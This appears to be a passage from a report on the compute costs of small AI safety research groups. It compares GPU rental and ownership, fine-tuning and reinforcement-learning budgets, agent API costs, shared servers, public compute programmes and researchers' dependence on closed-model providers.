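Training needs far more memory than generating text. For each parameter, ordinary fine-tuning stores the weight, its gradient and several high-precision numbers for the optimiser, about 16 bytes in total, compared with two for a 16-bit weight alone. Qwen3-32B therefore needs about 525 gigabytes, before counting any memory for the training data. Four H200s have 564 gigabytes, but only about 508 if 90% is usable, so eight are safer. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices alongside them, so a group whose study doesn't require ordinary fine-tuning may need only one or two H200s.

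Reinforcement learning adds a lot of token generation. A run of 200 steps, each with 64 prompts and eight 4,000-token traces per prompt, generates about 410 million tokens. This takes 182 GPU-hours at 626 tokens per second per H200, the speed measured on programming tasks. The training arithmetic takes another 57 GPU-hours if the GPUs reach 40% of their peak speed. Renting the GPUs for the run would cost about $1,290, three quarters of it for generation.

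A group that is training a model can't save money by buying the traces from a host, because the model changes after every training step and the host runs only the original weights. Renting or borrowing a node for a few days is usually the best option.

A managed training service such as Tinker is a better choice than self-hosting if it supports the model and the training method, because the company runs the GPUs and the group writes only the training loop. Credits from AI companies are little help for training. Anthropic's, for example, don't cover fine-tuning.

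### Long agent runs

An agent reads much more text than it writes, so its API cost depends mainly on how much of its input the seller bills at the cached price. If a group runs 1,000 agents for 100 calls each, and each agent's history grows steadily to 100,000 tokens, the agents read about 5 billion tokens, of which only 100 million are new. On V4.1 Flash off-peak, this input costs about $30 if every repeated token comes from the cache and $750 if none does. Output adds $6 at the 107 tokens per call in the coding-agent logs, or $126 if the model also reasons for 2,000 tokens before each call.

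At those prices, it is hard to save money by self-hosting instead of using an API with cheap cached input. A self-hosted Qwen3-32B would need 26 gigabytes of GPU memory for each history of 100,000 tokens, so an H200 could hold only two such histories alongside the model, with weights and cache both stored in 16-bit precision. While an agent waited for a program to finish, its history would either take up memory that other agents could use or have to be recomputed later.

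The machines on which agents run their code can cost more than the model. Nebius charges $0.53 an hour for a server with 16 processor cores, so 1,000 one-hour runs cost $530 if each agent has its own server. Several agents can often share a server if the study doesn't require them to be isolated from each other.

Self-hosting is the better choice when an experiment has to change an agent's earlier reasoning, which OpenAI and Anthropic restrict, or when the same model version has to stay available for months. A model with a small cache, such as V4.1 Flash on a full node, suits that work much better than Qwen3-32B.

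### Mixed approaches

A group can cheaply start on an API and move to its own GPUs later. A pilot of 200 prompts with 17,000-token traces costs about $2 on V4.1 Flash. If the group moves, it should repeat some of the pilot on its own GPUs with the same model and compare the results before combining traces from both sources.

Groups that rent GPUs should normally rent them for days instead of months. Eight H200s cost $31,536 for a month at $5.40 per GPU-hour. Ten reference jobs would use 79% of that time, and a group that rented only those hours would pay $24,890. A monthly contract would therefore have to be at least 21% cheaper per hour to match hourly rental, and a group with less work would need a larger discount.

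Sharing a server makes ownership affordable for groups that each need it only some of the time. A group that alone uses the eight-GPU H100 server for 20% of the year pays $86,475, or $6.17 per GPU-hour. If three such groups share it, each pays about $30,200, or $2.15 per GPU-hour. According to Atkins and colleagues, the University of Utah lets researchers use about 400 GPUs in other groups' machines as guests, and it now sells reserved time over several years in place of privately owned servers. Buying in bulk may also help. SCI Institute's *U Supercharges AI Computing Power with New GPUs* reports that the university paid $2.15 million for ten servers with 80 GPUs in total, or $215,000 per server.

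However, three safety groups sharing a server may all want it in the same weeks. CAIS's *New Project Approval Form* schedules its reviews after the deadlines of three large machine-learning conferences, and demand probably peaks just before those deadlines. Sharing with a chemistry or physics group would spread demand more evenly. Either way, the groups should agree on queue rules before they buy.

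Groups can also share API credits. Clemson University gives each user an individual allocation of OpenAI credits and releases a common pool gradually over the month so that early users can't empty it.

### Should a small group run servers at all?

The case against self-hosting is mostly the staff time it takes. That time makes up $2,400 of the $5,614 cost of a first self-hosted job, and it comes from someone whose skill is research. New models appear every few months, and each one means repeating some of the setup. The best open models also need a full node, so mistakes cost eight times as much as on one GPU. Even specialists have trouble. NHR@FAU, a German academic computing centre, planned to take its language-model service down for about five days from 31 August, but technical problems kept it mostly offline until 8 September, according to the centre's *Request LLM API key & documentation*.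 A PhD student who had the same problem just before a deadline might be unable to submit the paper.

Some people worry that relying on APIs gives companies too much control over safety research. Companies that sell closed models decide which outsiders get free credits, what counts as a priority and which prompts break the rules. Anthropic gives no reasons when it rejects an application, and only close collaborators of its employees can seek an exemption from the usage policy, so researchers with the fewest ties to the company have the least freedom to test its models. OpenAI tells safety researchers who lose access to file an appeal. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that the threat of suspension discourages independent testing and asks companies to protect good-faith researchers from it.

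That is a serious objection to relying on closed models, but running a server doesn't resolve it, because the group still can't download the weights of Claude or GPT. Only the companies, or a law that binds them, can give outsiders better access. The objection is weaker for open-weight models. Nine companies sold access to V4.1 Flash in November, so a group that loses its account with one can move to another.

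Public compute has limits too. UKRI asks how each project supports government priorities, and in January the NAIRR contributions of NVIDIA, Amazon and Google's cloud services were on pause. According to Dahan and colleagues, NAIRR applicants who request only government-funded resources can ask to keep their proposals hidden from its corporate partners, which is useful for groups that study those companies.

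Saving staff time matters more than independence for studies that need only text, so a small group should use an API for them unless it already has a working self-hosted setup. Independence matters more for work on activations or training, and for repeating old results after API providers drop a model. A group that may do such work should have at least one person who can load a model in vLLM and record its activations. Eight hours of practice on a rented H200 cost $43.
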